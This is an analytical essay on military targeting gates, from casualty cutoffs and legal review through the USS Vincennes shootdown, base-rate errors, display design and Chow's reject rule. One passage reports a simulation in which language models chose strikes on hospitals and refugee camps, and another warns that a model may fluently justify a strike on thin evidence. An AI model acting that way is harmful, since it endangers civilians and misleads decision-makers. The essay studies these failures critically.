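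The rules for an operation can include a casualty cutoff. If a strike is expected to kill or injure more civilians than the cutoff allows, the local commander may not approve it, and the case goes to a higher level for review. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) cites a report that the cutoff for urban strikes in Afghanistan in 2008 was 35. A case can also go up for review because of political risk, for instance when a weapon's effects might cross a border. Strikes can still go ahead if Washington sets no cutoff, because the combatant commander may choose one.

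The Pentagon dropped the cutoff from its targeting doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued that setting such a number forces officials to discuss how many civilian casualties they will accept. According to Defense Daily, the Pentagon answered that its estimation process was rigorous and routinely updated. Holewinski's argument is good, but officials can also come to treat a cutoff as an allowance. With a limit of 30, a strike expected to kill 29 people gets no senior review, even when the target is a single parked truck and the strike would plainly be disproportionate.

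Military lawyers have limited formal power over strikes. Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders "when necessary". American forces place lawyers, called judge advocates, in headquarters and operations centres. They read the file, question the identification and the estimate, and give an opinion, but the commander can go ahead against their advice. The eight steps in the Joint Chiefs' initial harm analysis include confirming that a target complies with the law, but they don't include legal review. Whether a strike must wait for an absent lawyer depends on the command's own orders. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks.

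Speed further weakens legal review as a gate. A lawyer can read the file on one compound, but with hundreds of targets a day, the lawyer is more likely to advise on a category of target or a tool's settings. Nobody with legal training may then see the individual case.

### Which gates software can apply

Map boundaries and list searches are easy to encode. Other questions are harder to encode, mostly because answering them requires facts that are not in the file or weighing factors against each other without an agreed scale.

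| Gate | What software can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted target | Whether the location and target type are authorised | Whether behaviour shows hostile intent |
| Positive identification | Whether the required sources are in the file, and how old they are | Whether the sources are right |
| No-strike list | Whether the location matches an entry | Whether the list lacks a site, or a listed site has lost its protection |
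| Civilian harm | The area affected, the expected casualties, the date of the image | Who is there now, and whether the harm would be excessive |
| Approval authority | Whether the estimate exceeds the cutoff | Whether some other risk calls for a more senior decision |
| Legal advice | Whether a lawyer has signed | Whether the advice is sound |

The middle column mostly lists checks on paperwork. Software does these better than an officer at the end of a long shift, so there is a strong case for automating them. The risk is that an approver who sees six green marks will take them for six judgements about the target, when the program has only confirmed that certain fields are filled in.

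Whoever writes the program also has to decide how it handles missing or outdated information. Under American doctrine, the default depends on the gate: a missing identification stops the case, a missing no-strike entry lets it through, and an old image adds a warning. A program will apply these defaults to every target on the list, even when a case looks odd and a human analyst could depart from them.

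### One target through all the gates

In an invented case, software flags a two-storey building at the edge of a town as a workshop where the enemy assembles drones. The rules of engagement allow attacks on drone production in that district. Images of crates and an intercepted phone call both support the identification. The building is not on the no-strike list. Analysts expect four civilian deaths in the houses next door, and the cutoff is ten, so a colonel may approve the strike. The lawyer weighs the four expected deaths against a workshop that supplies daily attacks, and does not object.

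But the image behind the estimate is 130 days old, and a waiver is possible only if nothing suggests a change nearby. The traffic data that led the software to flag the workshop also show that, for the past month, about sixty people have walked to the house next door every weekday morning. The strike therefore doesn't qualify for a waiver and should wait for a new image.

Whether the case waits depends on how someone encoded the gate. A program that accepts any image under 180 days old would let it through. One with a 90-day limit would stop it and require a waiver, which a busy officer might grant after searching the intelligence reports but forgetting the traffic data. If the house next door has become a school, the no-strike search missed it and the estimate of four deaths is far too low. In that case, the colonel had no authority to approve the strike, and the lawyer's advice was sound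 but based on the wrong facts.

### Aegis and the ethical governor

The US Navy has been encoding engagement rules for about four decades in Aegis, the radar, computer and missile system on its cruisers and destroyers. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes these rules, which sailors call doctrine, in his 2018 book *Army of None*. The crew write if-then statements about the objects the radar is tracking, based on measurements such as speed, altitude and heading. When an object meets the conditions, the system carries out the specified action, which may be an alert or, in the most automatic setting, a missile launch. The captain decides which statements are active, and the crew can block firing. The same ship can therefore operate in either approval mode or veto mode.

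Aegis suits such gates because its inputs are physical measurements, and few civilian objects at sea behave like an incoming missile. The rules become less reliable when civilians share the airspace, as they did around the USS Vincennes. Kahn and colleagues say the crew in that case overruled a correct output, while Crootof blames automation bias, because Aegis showed the airliner with the icon of a fighter jet. The Navy's investigation does not fully support either account. It found that Aegis had measured the flight accurately, including its steady climb, and that members of the crew had identified it as a fighter and reported it descending. According to that finding, the crew introduced the wrong label, and the screen then displayed it to everyone else.

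Between 2007 and 2009, with US Army funding, the Georgia Institute of Technology roboticist Ronald Arkin designed an "ethical governor", a component that checks a robot's decision to fire before it reaches the weapon. Programmers write the laws of war and the rules of engagement as logical constraints that forbid or require actions. The governor blocks firing by default and permits a shot only if no constraint forbids it and at least one requires it. Another routine then searches for a weapon and aiming point that keep the expected civilian harm acceptable relative to the target's military value.

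Arkin's team ran the governor in simulation. One scenario came from a real case in 2006, when a drone filmed a large group of Taliban fighters at a funeral in Afghanistan and American officers held fire because their rules protected cemeteries. The governor also blocked the attack. Arkin argued that a robot might eventually follow the law better than soldiers do, because it would not shoot out of fear or anger.

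The governor's logic is sound within its limits, but its input must already identify the place as a cemetery and the people as fighters, and people and machines get these identifications wrong. Arkin acknowledged that telling combatants from civilians was an unsolved problem. Someone must also give each target a number for its military value, which settles most of the proportionality question before the program runs.

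The Australian researchers Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott later proposed a narrower system they call minimally-just AI. Their software would leave the choice of target to people and only block attacks on anything it identifies as protected, such as a vehicle with a red cross or a person surrendering. This seems the better division of labour. If the program overlooks a red cross, the human checks still apply, and a false alarm would cause a delay or a missed target. But an enemy could paint red crosses on its trucks, so commanders would want an override, and someone would have to decide who may use it.

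### Language models and the law of targeting

The best public numbers on how language models choose targets come from Drinkall, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute. He ran 30 simulated crises with each of three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. In every run, the same model played all six invented countries in an aerial conflict over 14 turns. Each country chose three actions per turn from a menu of 30, half of which were strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use ones such as power stations, and five on civilian ones such as hospitals and refugee camps.

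All three models attacked civilian targets, in about 17 percent of runs for Gemini, a third for GPT-4o and two thirds for LLaMA. The average number of civilian strikes per run was 0.9 for Gemini, 1.5 for GPT-4o and 3.5 for LLaMA, though only the gap between Gemini and LLaMA was statistically significant. The region of the conflict made little difference to these strikes. Strikes on dual-use targets were much more common, at 15 to 17 per run, with no significant difference between models. Drinkall also gave each dual-use or civilian target a casualty figure taken from past attacks. The average figure per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

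Each run involved 252 choices, with six countries making three choices on each of 14 turns. Even LLaMA picked civilian targets about 1.4 percent of the time, compared with about 17 percent, or 42 strikes per run, if the choices had been random. Drinkall notes that the models may have been more aggressive because half the options were strikes, and he had no human players for comparison. All three models are now old. The test also measured what the models chose in a war game, not whether they know the law.

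Even so, one strike on a hospital is too many. Drinkall's menu labelled the hospital as a hospital, so a simple search of a no-strike list would have caught it. Checking a list would not resolve the 15 to 17 strikes on dual-use targets, because each needs a judgement about proportionality. The results suggest that a language model can propose targets to the gates, but they are poor evidence for letting it replace a gate.

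Another way to test models is to give them openly unlawful orders and count the refusals, as Mavi and colleagues did in 2025. Drinkall doubts that this is enough, since real cases are seldom so clear. The same doubt applies to using a language model to draft the legal justification for a strike. A good draft could save a lawyer time and show which facts are missing. But a model asked to justify a strike will probably do so fluently even when the evidence is thin, and a tired reader may be persuaded. It would be safer to ask the model for the best case against the strike. Drinkall's models wrote out reasons for their choices, but he left analysing them to later work.

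### The supplier's terms of use

The company that makes a model can add its own gate, in the contract or by training the model to refuse certain requests. Only the company can waive this gate. Unlike a commander or a lawyer, the company is outside the chain of command and normally sees neither the target nor the file.

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. Anthropic relaxed its terms for national security customers but kept prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that term, and Anthropic refused. President Trump and Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing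 business with it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the Pentagon's reasons in a memorandum. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes it from the appeal ruling. Michael objected to the refusal and to Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael said the episode raised "material doubts" about whether the company might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no back door or remote kill switch. It regards the designation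 as retaliation for its public statements on AI safety.

Courts have split over the two designations. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco set one aside, having called the government's record "slim". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, under a broader law, by two votes to one. The majority held that the risk depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour with every new version it trains. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at sabotage and deception, not at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions on its product.

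Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the court probably would. Meanwhile the designation stands. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, reports that by September the Pentagon had shifted about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic. A presidential memorandum in June barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approves.

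The Pentagon has a fair point about control. A no-strike list has a known owner, a log of changes and rules for emergencies, and a commander would reasonably want the same for anything else that can stop a strike. But Anthropic had stated its two restrictions in the contract, and the Pentagon could have bought from another supplier without calling the company a security risk.

The gate also restricted targeting less than the dispute suggests. A ban on autonomous warfare does not cover a model that helps rank a thousand targets for an officer who approves each in a few seconds, and Claude was working inside Maven under those terms. Crootof considers suppliers a weak check anyway, because they want the next contract and the government shields them from product liability. She would rather rely on the military's own procedures, but she writes that the Pentagon under Hegseth eliminated the posts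 of about 166 people it had hired to reduce civilian harm.

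## How are guesses about identity and intent formed and shown to the person deciding?

Most of the gates work on a label that somebody has already attached to the target. On a military display, the label usually appears as a coloured symbol, with red for hostile. Radars measure position and speed, and cameras record shapes, but a person or a program has to infer from such data that a target is hostile. The label is therefore a hypothesis, and the symbol looks the same whether the evidence for it is strong or weak.

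### The labels and the evidence behind them

NATO forces share a standard set of identity labels, and American displays use much the same set. A new contact is pending until someone evaluates it, and becomes unknown if the evaluation doesn't settle what it is. A neutral contact appears to support neither side, like most airliners and fishing boats. A friend is a contact that someone has positively identified as friendly, while an assumed friend only seems friendly from its behaviour or where it came from. A suspect contact may belong to the enemy, and a hostile one is a contact that someone has declared to be the enemy's.

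Officers can base a label on a contact's characteristics, behaviour, origin or nationality, so an aircraft can become suspect merely because of the airfield it left. A hostile symbol does not in itself give permission to fire. (The word invites confusion, because in the radio code of American pilots a "hostile" is an enemy they may shoot at, and an enemy they may not yet shoot at is a "bandit".)

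The most direct electronic evidence of an aircraft's identity comes from identification friend or foe (IFF), a system that sends a coded radio query to the aircraft's transponder. A correct encrypted reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken. Operators also consider the aircraft's radar signals, height, speed and course, airline schedules, and whether the aircraft answers warnings.

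Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, count about twelve such variables in naval air defence and explain why two or three of them are rarely enough to judge an aircraft's identity or intent. Crews generally don't regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as a threat and are more wary of one below 10,000, but many aircraft of all kinds fly in between. A single reading also describes only one moment, so the direction of change often matters more than the latest value.

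On land the evidence is often worse. Fighters without uniforms carry no transponder, and an analyst or a program may have to use phone records, movements and acquaintances to infer whether someone belongs to an armed group.

### Why intent is harder to infer

Identity is a fact about the present, and a pilot can sometimes establish it by flying alongside and looking. Intent concerns what a person will do next, and that person may be bluffing, may change course within a minute, or may not know that anyone is watching.

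Hutchins and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that flies towards a warship and ignores its radio warnings. The pilot may be attacking the ship, trying only to harass it, or flying without a radio that can receive the warnings. If the aircraft slows down at low altitude, the pilot could be trying to aim better or could have another reason. More precise tracking would not show which explanation is right, because the track would be the same in each case.

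Where the rules of engagement require hostile intent, someone has to judge both identity and intent. When fighters wear no uniform, the two judgements tend to merge, because behaviour is often the main evidence of who they are. A man digging beside a road at night may be burying a bomb or mending a water pipe, so labelling him "hostile" involves guessing both what he is doing and whose side he is on.

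Crews can't simply wait for certainty. In May 1987 the American frigate Stark held its fire as an Iraqi jet approached, and the jet's two missiles killed 37 sailors. Crews patrolling the Persian Gulf a year later all knew about the attack.

### What "95 percent" can hide

Suppose a classifier sorts people into fighters and civilians and correctly classifies 95 percent of each. An armed force runs it on 10,000 people, of whom 1 percent are fighters. It flags 95 of the 100 fighters, but it also flags 495 of the 9,900 civilians, so only about 16 percent of its flags are correct. If 20 percent of the group were fighters, about 83 percent of its flags would be correct.

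| Among 10,000 people | 1% are fighters | 20% are fighters |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 95 of 100 | 1,900 of 2,000 |
| Civilians flagged | 495 of 9,900 | 400 of 8,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 16% | 83% |

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer using odds. The classifier flags 95 percent of fighters and 5 percent of civilians, so a flag multiplies the odds that someone is a fighter by 95/5, or 19. Odds of 1 to 99 become 19 to 99, a probability of 16 percent. A flag is more likely right than wrong only if fighters make up more than 5 percent of the people searched. For 95 percent of flags to be right, half of the people searched would have to be fighters.

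A second test of the same quality would multiply the odds by 19 again and raise the 16 percent to 78 percent, but only if its errors were independent of the first test's. A second program using the same phone records might add almost no information.

A screen showing only "95%" omits the base rate, meaning the share of fighters among the people searched, and leaves unclear what the number measures. It could be accuracy in a test, the share of past flags that proved correct, or the model's own score for this person, which perhaps nobody has compared with outcomes. Test accuracy can be especially misleading because, where 1 percent of people are fighters, a program that calls everyone a civilian is 99 percent accurate.

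In the earlier example, 95 percent of the commander's 200 listed targets were assumed to be right, so about ten were wrong. If 95 percent had instead been the classifier's accuracy, and 1 percent of the people searched were fighters, about 168 of the 200 would have been wrong.

If analysts start from a lead, such as a known commander's phone, instead of searching a whole population, the base rate among the people they look at may well be 20 percent or more. The same tool can therefore be useful in one search and dangerous in another. But nobody can count the fighters in a district at war, so the base rate is an estimate, and it can change quickly. If fighters leave a neighbourhood and families return, more of the flags will be wrong, even though the tool and its test score haven't changed.

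Some scores already account for the base rate, so a reviewer who adjusts for it again will be too sceptical. The screen therefore has to make clear whether the score includes it. If the base rate is unknown, showing a range would be more honest. For this classifier, if the share of fighters could be anywhere from 1 to 20 percent, the range would be 16 to 83 correct flags in every hundred.

### The USS Vincennes

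On the morning of 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. About seven minutes later the cruiser hit it with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The main official account is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, could compare the ship's data tapes with what the crew remembered.

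The tapes show a normal flight. The airliner climbed steadily from take-off and stayed inside its 20-mile-wide air corridor. It answered IFF challenges in Mode III, which civilian and military aircraft both use. The crew nevertheless came to believe that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards them.

Bandar Abbas served both military and civilian flights, and an operator labelled the aircraft "unknown-assumed enemy" as soon as it was over water. The identification supervisor then saw a reply on a separate readout. It was in Mode II, a military mode, and used a code that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. He had selected the airliner on his console, but the readout did not follow it automatically and stayed set to the area around Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty concluded that the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there, because the weather that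 day was carrying signals unusually far.

The supervisor reported a possible F-14 to the whole team, and someone typed "F-14" beside the symbol on the large screen. The main system never recorded a Mode II reply from the airliner. The supervisor had also looked at the airline schedule, but the flight had left 27 minutes late. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft. The captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to acknowledge this and went on dealing with the gunboats, which he considered the more urgent threat.

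Rogers had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 miles, but he held off when the aircraft reached that distance. At about 15 miles, the petty officer tracking it began to report that it was descending. He kept repeating this, eventually shouting. Rogers decided to fire within about 30 seconds of the first report. According to the tapes, the aircraft was then above 12,000 feet and still climbing. Several of the crew later remembered a height of about 7,800 feet, which was its height as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

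Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist how this could have happened. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the petty officer was convinced an F-14 was attacking and unconsciously distorted the data to fit. Fogarty thought the petty officer or his listeners might also have confused altitude with range, which really was falling. Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but they were all on the same noisy voice circuits, so their accounts may not have been independent.

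The displays made the mistake easier because the ship's large screens showed position, course and speed but could not show altitude in real time. To notice a climb, an operator had to read a number on a small console, remember it and compare it with the next one. Rogers's air-defence adviser had such a console in front of him but didn't check it. He testified that he had no reason to doubt the people reporting to him.

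The crew of the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, were tracking the same aircraft. Their captain judged it no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship and partly because he doubted an F-14 could do much damage to a ship. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as an airliner and telling the officer in charge of tactics, who didn't recall hearing them. The Sides was not in the gunfight, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to Rogers, but it shows that a crew could reach a different conclusion about the same radar contact.

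The false picture also persisted after the attack. That evening, the Vincennes still reported an F-14 at 7,800 feet and descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, at first told the public that the plane was diving and outside its usual corridor.

### Did the system identify an airliner?

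The official investigation contradicts the claim by Kahn and colleagues that the crew rejected a correct identification by Aegis. In his endorsement of the report, Crowe wrote that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". Its radar operators couldn't tell a large aircraft from a small one. Aegis had an accurate track and an IFF code, but people labelled the aircraft, so the crew had no machine identification to reject.

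The claim has some truth to it, because the system held better information than the captain received. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. In this case, then, people trusted their colleagues' reports over an instrument that nobody checked.

Crowe disagreed with Fogarty about how much the errors mattered. He argued that without the F-14 report, the contact would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile" and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe is probably right about how the rules worked that day, but his argument also shows how much depended on the first label. He wrote that Rogers was entitled to suspect the aircraft until someone proved otherwise, and "the proof never came", but an airliner whose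 pilot is not listening to the distress frequency cannot supply that proof.

The investigation has limits as a source. The Navy was judging its own officers. Fogarty's team did not have the airliner's flight recorder and could not reconstruct what Rogers and his two main advisers had called up on their consoles. Crowe acknowledged in 1992 that the ship had been in Iranian waters, which the published report does not mention. The report is therefore better evidence about the data and the voice circuits than about how the fight began.

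The main evidence looks rather different when set against both explanations at once.

| Evidence | If it is an airliner | If it is an attacking F-14 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady climb | Expected after take-off | Possible, but odd for an attack |
| Mode III replies | Expected | Possible, since military aircraft use it too |
| One Mode II reply, never repeated | Must come from another aircraft | Expected, but more than once |
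| No answer to warnings | Likely if the pilot isn't listening | Expected |
| No radar signals detected | Possible | Possible with the radar switched off |
| Course towards the ship | Expected, as the ship was under the corridor | Expected |
| A few miles off the corridor's centre | Possible | Possible |

The last four rows barely help distinguish the two explanations, yet Rogers included versions of all four among his reasons for firing. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is about equally likely under either explanation barely changes the odds, however alarming it feels. The crew was wrong about the two pieces of evidence that would have distinguished the explanations best, the climb and the Mode II reply.

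### The Navy's experiments with a better screen

The Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. Its groundwork included an analysis of 14 real incidents involving Aegis cruisers. Hutchins and colleagues report that officers made about 87 percent of their assessments of the situation by recognising a familiar pattern, and the rest by building a story to explain the facts. Recognition is fast and often right, but an officer who has recognised an F-14 has little reason to keep looking for other explanations.

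The researchers then watched experienced officers work with simulated versions of the existing displays. In this baseline study, six pairs, each a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, went through four scenarios of about 25 minutes, with 11 to 14 important contacts in each. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) lists the errors that such tests revealed. Officers mixed up track numbers, remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, and attached an event to the wrong contact. Some kept their first assessment for the whole scenario, whatever information came in later. These mistakes were much the same as those on the Vincennes, even though the officers in the laboratory were not under fire.

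The team built a prototype screen to help with these problems. One panel plotted each aircraft's height and distance as a line, so that officers could quickly see a climb. Another, called "basis for assessment", listed the evidence for and against the current explanation of a contact, what was still unknown, and what an officer would have to assume to accept that explanation. For example, calling an aircraft a threat might mean assuming that it carried a weapon, and seeing that assumption listed could prompt the captain to send a friendly aircraft to look. Officers could switch between threat, non-threat and unknown to see how well the same data fitted each.

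Eight expert teams tested an early version in a simulator. Each ran two scenarios with its usual displays and two with the prototype added, in a balanced order. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions near a coast, with many ambiguous contacts and little time.

With the prototype, teams identified significantly more of the contacts that independent experts considered critical at the early and middle checks. The difference had disappeared by the late check, perhaps because the dangerous contacts were obvious by then. Teams using the prototype were also more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats, and they spent less time asking each other for basic data. The number of contacts they warned or illuminated with radar did not differ. Morrison and colleagues suggest that these may be poor measures, since a captain who understands the situation clearly might prefer not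 to provoke anyone. This explanation may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

This is decent evidence that a better display helps experts keep track of a crowded scene, but weaker evidence that the evidence panel helps. The designers lacked the resources to test the panels separately, and participants looked at the summary, the flight profile and the list of responses more often than at the evidence panel. Participants rated the evidence panel highly for avoiding attacks on friendly or neutral contacts, but the study did not measure whether they made fewer such attacks. A team that defends itself sooner against real threats could in principle also fire sooner at an airliner. The sample was also small, and the designers were testing their own product. Their 1998 paper, *Implications of Decision Making Research for Decision Support and Displays*, says that significant work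 remained on how to design such systems and train people to use them.

### What a reviewer needs in order to disagree

A reviewer can reject a recommendation on a hunch, but needs to see more than the conclusion to reject it for a reason. In the invented drone workshop example from the discussion of gates, a minimal screen would show the colonel a red box marked "drone workshop, 95%" and a button to approve. The colonel would have little basis for disagreeing except a general distrust of the software.

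A better screen would trace each piece of evidence to its source. The crates appear in a satellite image, the phone call comes from an intercept, and the flag comes from traffic data. If an analyst's note about the crates only describes the same image, the screen should count the two as one source. On the Vincennes, the F-14 label would have looked much weaker if the screen had shown that it came from one reply, which appeared on a separate readout and not in the main system.

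The screen should also show how old each item is. TADMUS participants could see how long ago an alert had occurred instead of its clock time, because officers wanted to know the elapsed time. A label's age should be the age of the evidence behind it, not the time since the screen was last refreshed. The workshop's image is 130 days old, so "130 days" should appear beside the word "workshop".

The person deciding has to be able to see conflicting evidence without searching for it. For example, a program that extracts only signs of military activity from the workshop's traffic data would leave out the people who walk to the house next door.

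The rival explanations should include a civilian one. A screen that offers only "drone workshop" and "ammunition store" gives the colonel a choice between two targets. It would be more useful if the screen also listed "furniture workshop" and showed what each explanation predicts. A drone workshop and a furniture workshop would both produce crates, but only one of them would explain the phone call, if the translation is right.

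The screen should state what nobody has checked. "No match on the no-strike list" does not mean that an analyst searched recent imagery for unlisted schools and found none. If nobody has looked at the house next door, the screen should list it as "not checked".

Even a screen with all of this can't show options that the software discarded earlier. Talbert, an Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports US Special Operations Command, argues in *The Triage Trap* (2026) that this is a different problem from automation bias, because the reviewer never sees the alternative. He describes an exercise in which an AI system was monitoring hotel cameras. A role-player in a simple disguise left by a side door, and the system ranked that camera's feed below others with more confident matches. After another sensor suggested that he had left, an analyst rewound the footage and found him. This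 is one anecdote in an opinion piece, but Talbert's remedy seems sensible. He wants doctrine to specify when a system must present competing hypotheses, other targets or its uncertainty, even if this takes longer.

All this information may overwhelm the reviewer. The Vincennes crew had accurate altitude data on their consoles and didn't use it. After seeing a mock-up of the Aegis displays, Crowe wanted a way to separate crucial information from the rest. The TADMUS participants found the text-heavy panels harder to use. So the first view should probably show only the label, its age, the strongest evidence against it and the main unchecked item, with the sources one click away. Talbert adds that if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one, people will approve by default.

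When a missile is seconds from the ship, nobody will read even the short version, and the crew will have to rely on rules they set beforehand. The workshop won't move, so a colonel who sees "house next door: not checked" can send someone to look.

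## When should a system hold, abstain or hand the case to a person?

The colonel can send someone to look at the house next door because there is only one workshop to consider. When software proposes hundreds of targets a day, somebody has to decide in advance which ones will get that attention, and the software will usually apply the decision. A hold stops a proposed attack until a person releases it or a stated condition is met, such as the arrival of a new image. Abstention means the system does not classify a target because its evidence is too weak. Deferral means passing the case to a human reviewer. Abstention alone does not prevent an attack, because the next program or officer in the pipeline may treat "unclassified" as "no objection".

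### Chow's reject rule

Designers of machines that read printed characters faced the same problem decades ago. A machine could guess at a smudged digit or set it aside for a clerk, which cost money. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the best policy in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). It multiplies the loss from a mistake by the chance of making it for each option, then selects the option with the smallest result.

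Let p be the probability that attacking a proposed target would be lawful. Suppose that approving an unlawful target carries a penalty of 100, rejecting a lawful one a penalty of 5, and a human review a penalty of 1. These numbers are invented, and only their ratios matter. Suppose for now that the reviewer is always right.

Approval is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is 100(1 − p). Rejection is a mistake with probability p, so its expected loss is 5p. Review has a loss of 1 whatever p is. Approval therefore has a lower expected loss than review when p is above 0.99, and rejection does when p is below 0.20. Cases between those two values go to a person.

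The band is lopsided because one kind of mistake is weighted twenty times as heavily as the other. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for errors of equal weight. If a review is weighted a fifth as heavily as such an error, the machine decides whenever the estimated probability of either answer is above 80 percent.

Now suppose cases arrive faster than the reviewers can handle them. Each review delays others, so the loss assigned to it rises from 1 to 4. The same two comparisons then give thresholds of 0.96 and 0.80.

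| Probability that the target is lawful | Review costs 1 | Review costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.20 | Reject | Reject |
| 0.20 to 0.80 | Review | Reject |
| 0.80 to 0.96 | Review | Review |
| 0.96 to 0.99 | Review | Approve |
| Above 0.99 | Approve | Approve |

Most of the change affects doubtful targets between 0.20 and 0.80, which the system now rejects. That may frustrate a commander, but it doesn't endanger civilians. The 0.96 to 0.99 row is worrying because the system now approves those targets without human review, and between one and four in every hundred are unlawful. This happens only because the reviewers have more work, not because anyone has decided that a wrongful strike matters less. If the penalty assigned to a review rises above about 4.8, the review band disappears and the system approves everything above 0.95.

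Real reviewers also make mistakes, and they make more when rushed. Suppose they miss half of the unlawful targets but never reject a lawful one. With the cost of a review back at 1, review is worthwhile only when the probability that a target is lawful is between about 0.93 and 0.98, and the rule rejects everything below that range. If reviewers approve whatever they see, review is never worthwhile. Under this rule, then, poor reviewing mainly leads to fewer attacks on doubtful targets. A headquarters in a hurry could easily lower the threshold for approval without raising the one for rejection.

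### Does a legal duty have a price?

A lawyer could object to the whole exercise. Article 57 requires the officer to do everything feasible to verify a target, and nothing in it allows the officer to weigh a family's lives against ten minutes of a captain's time. A duty is a constraint, so the officer must first rule out the options that breach it and only then compare the rest. On this view, it would be wrong to use 100 or any other figure to weigh lives against time.

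Any confidence threshold implies a judgement about how much worse a wrongful approval is than a review, even if nobody writes it down. Letting a system approve cases without review above a threshold t means treating a wrongful approval as 1/(1 − t) times as bad as a review. That is 20 times at 95 percent, 100 times at 99 percent and 1,000 times at 99.9 percent. An officer who chose 95 percent because it sounded high has still set the ratio at 20. A force that reviews every case makes a similar judgement when it decides how many minutes to spend on each.

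This reply seems right, but it shows only that a trade-off exists, not that acting on it is lawful. If a reviewer is free and has time to look, a score of 0.995 is a weak reason to skip the review. Chow's rule is easier to defend if it applies only after the constraints. A missing identification or a match on the no-strike list would then cause a hold at any value of p, and the rule would help decide which of the remaining cases get the longest review. Writing the ratio down at least lets the lawyer challenge it.

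The probability p is a harder problem, and at best it covers only the identification of the target. Engineers can test whether a program recognises launchers, because someone can later establish what a vehicle was. But there is no collection of past strikes with agreed answers on whether the expected civilian harm was excessive, so nobody can test a program's estimate of whether a strike is lawful.

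*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which are impossible to get in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that errors in the probabilities upset the rule's balance between mistakes and rejections, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of object. If a program gives a group of targets a score of 0.995 when only 90 percent of them are lawful, the expected loss from approving one appears to be 0.5 but is really 10, ten times the loss assigned to a review.

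Checking a threshold as high as 0.99 also takes a lot of data. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in a hundred approvals is wrong, an army would need about 300 verified cases with no errors. It would need a new set of cases for each kind of target and whenever conditions changed.

### What the statistical guarantees cover

Selective prediction doesn't require exact probabilities. The system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and abstains otherwise. *ShiftGuard* (2026) describes a method by Geifman and El-Yaniv for choosing the threshold. Engineers run the system on labelled cases, rank them by confidence, and use a statistical margin to find a threshold above which the error rate stays below a chosen limit, say 2 percent. The limit will very probably hold for new cases too, if they come from the same source as the test cases. But it applies to the average over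 all the answers, so a system that meets a 2 percent limit could still make most of its errors on ambulances.

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of one. Engineers take, say, 99 labelled cases and measure how badly the model's output fitted the true label in each. For 90 percent coverage, they use the 90th smallest misfit as the cutoff. For a new vehicle, the system lists every label whose misfit is no larger than the cutoff. If the list is "launcher" and "fuel truck", the system can hold the case or defer it. The true label will be on the list at least 90 percent of the time, however poor the model is, provided that the new case and the old ones were equally likely to come in any order. This guarantee is also an average over all cases. If 5 percent of the vehicles are ambulances, a system could leave "ambulance" off the list for all of them and still reach 90 percent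 coverage.

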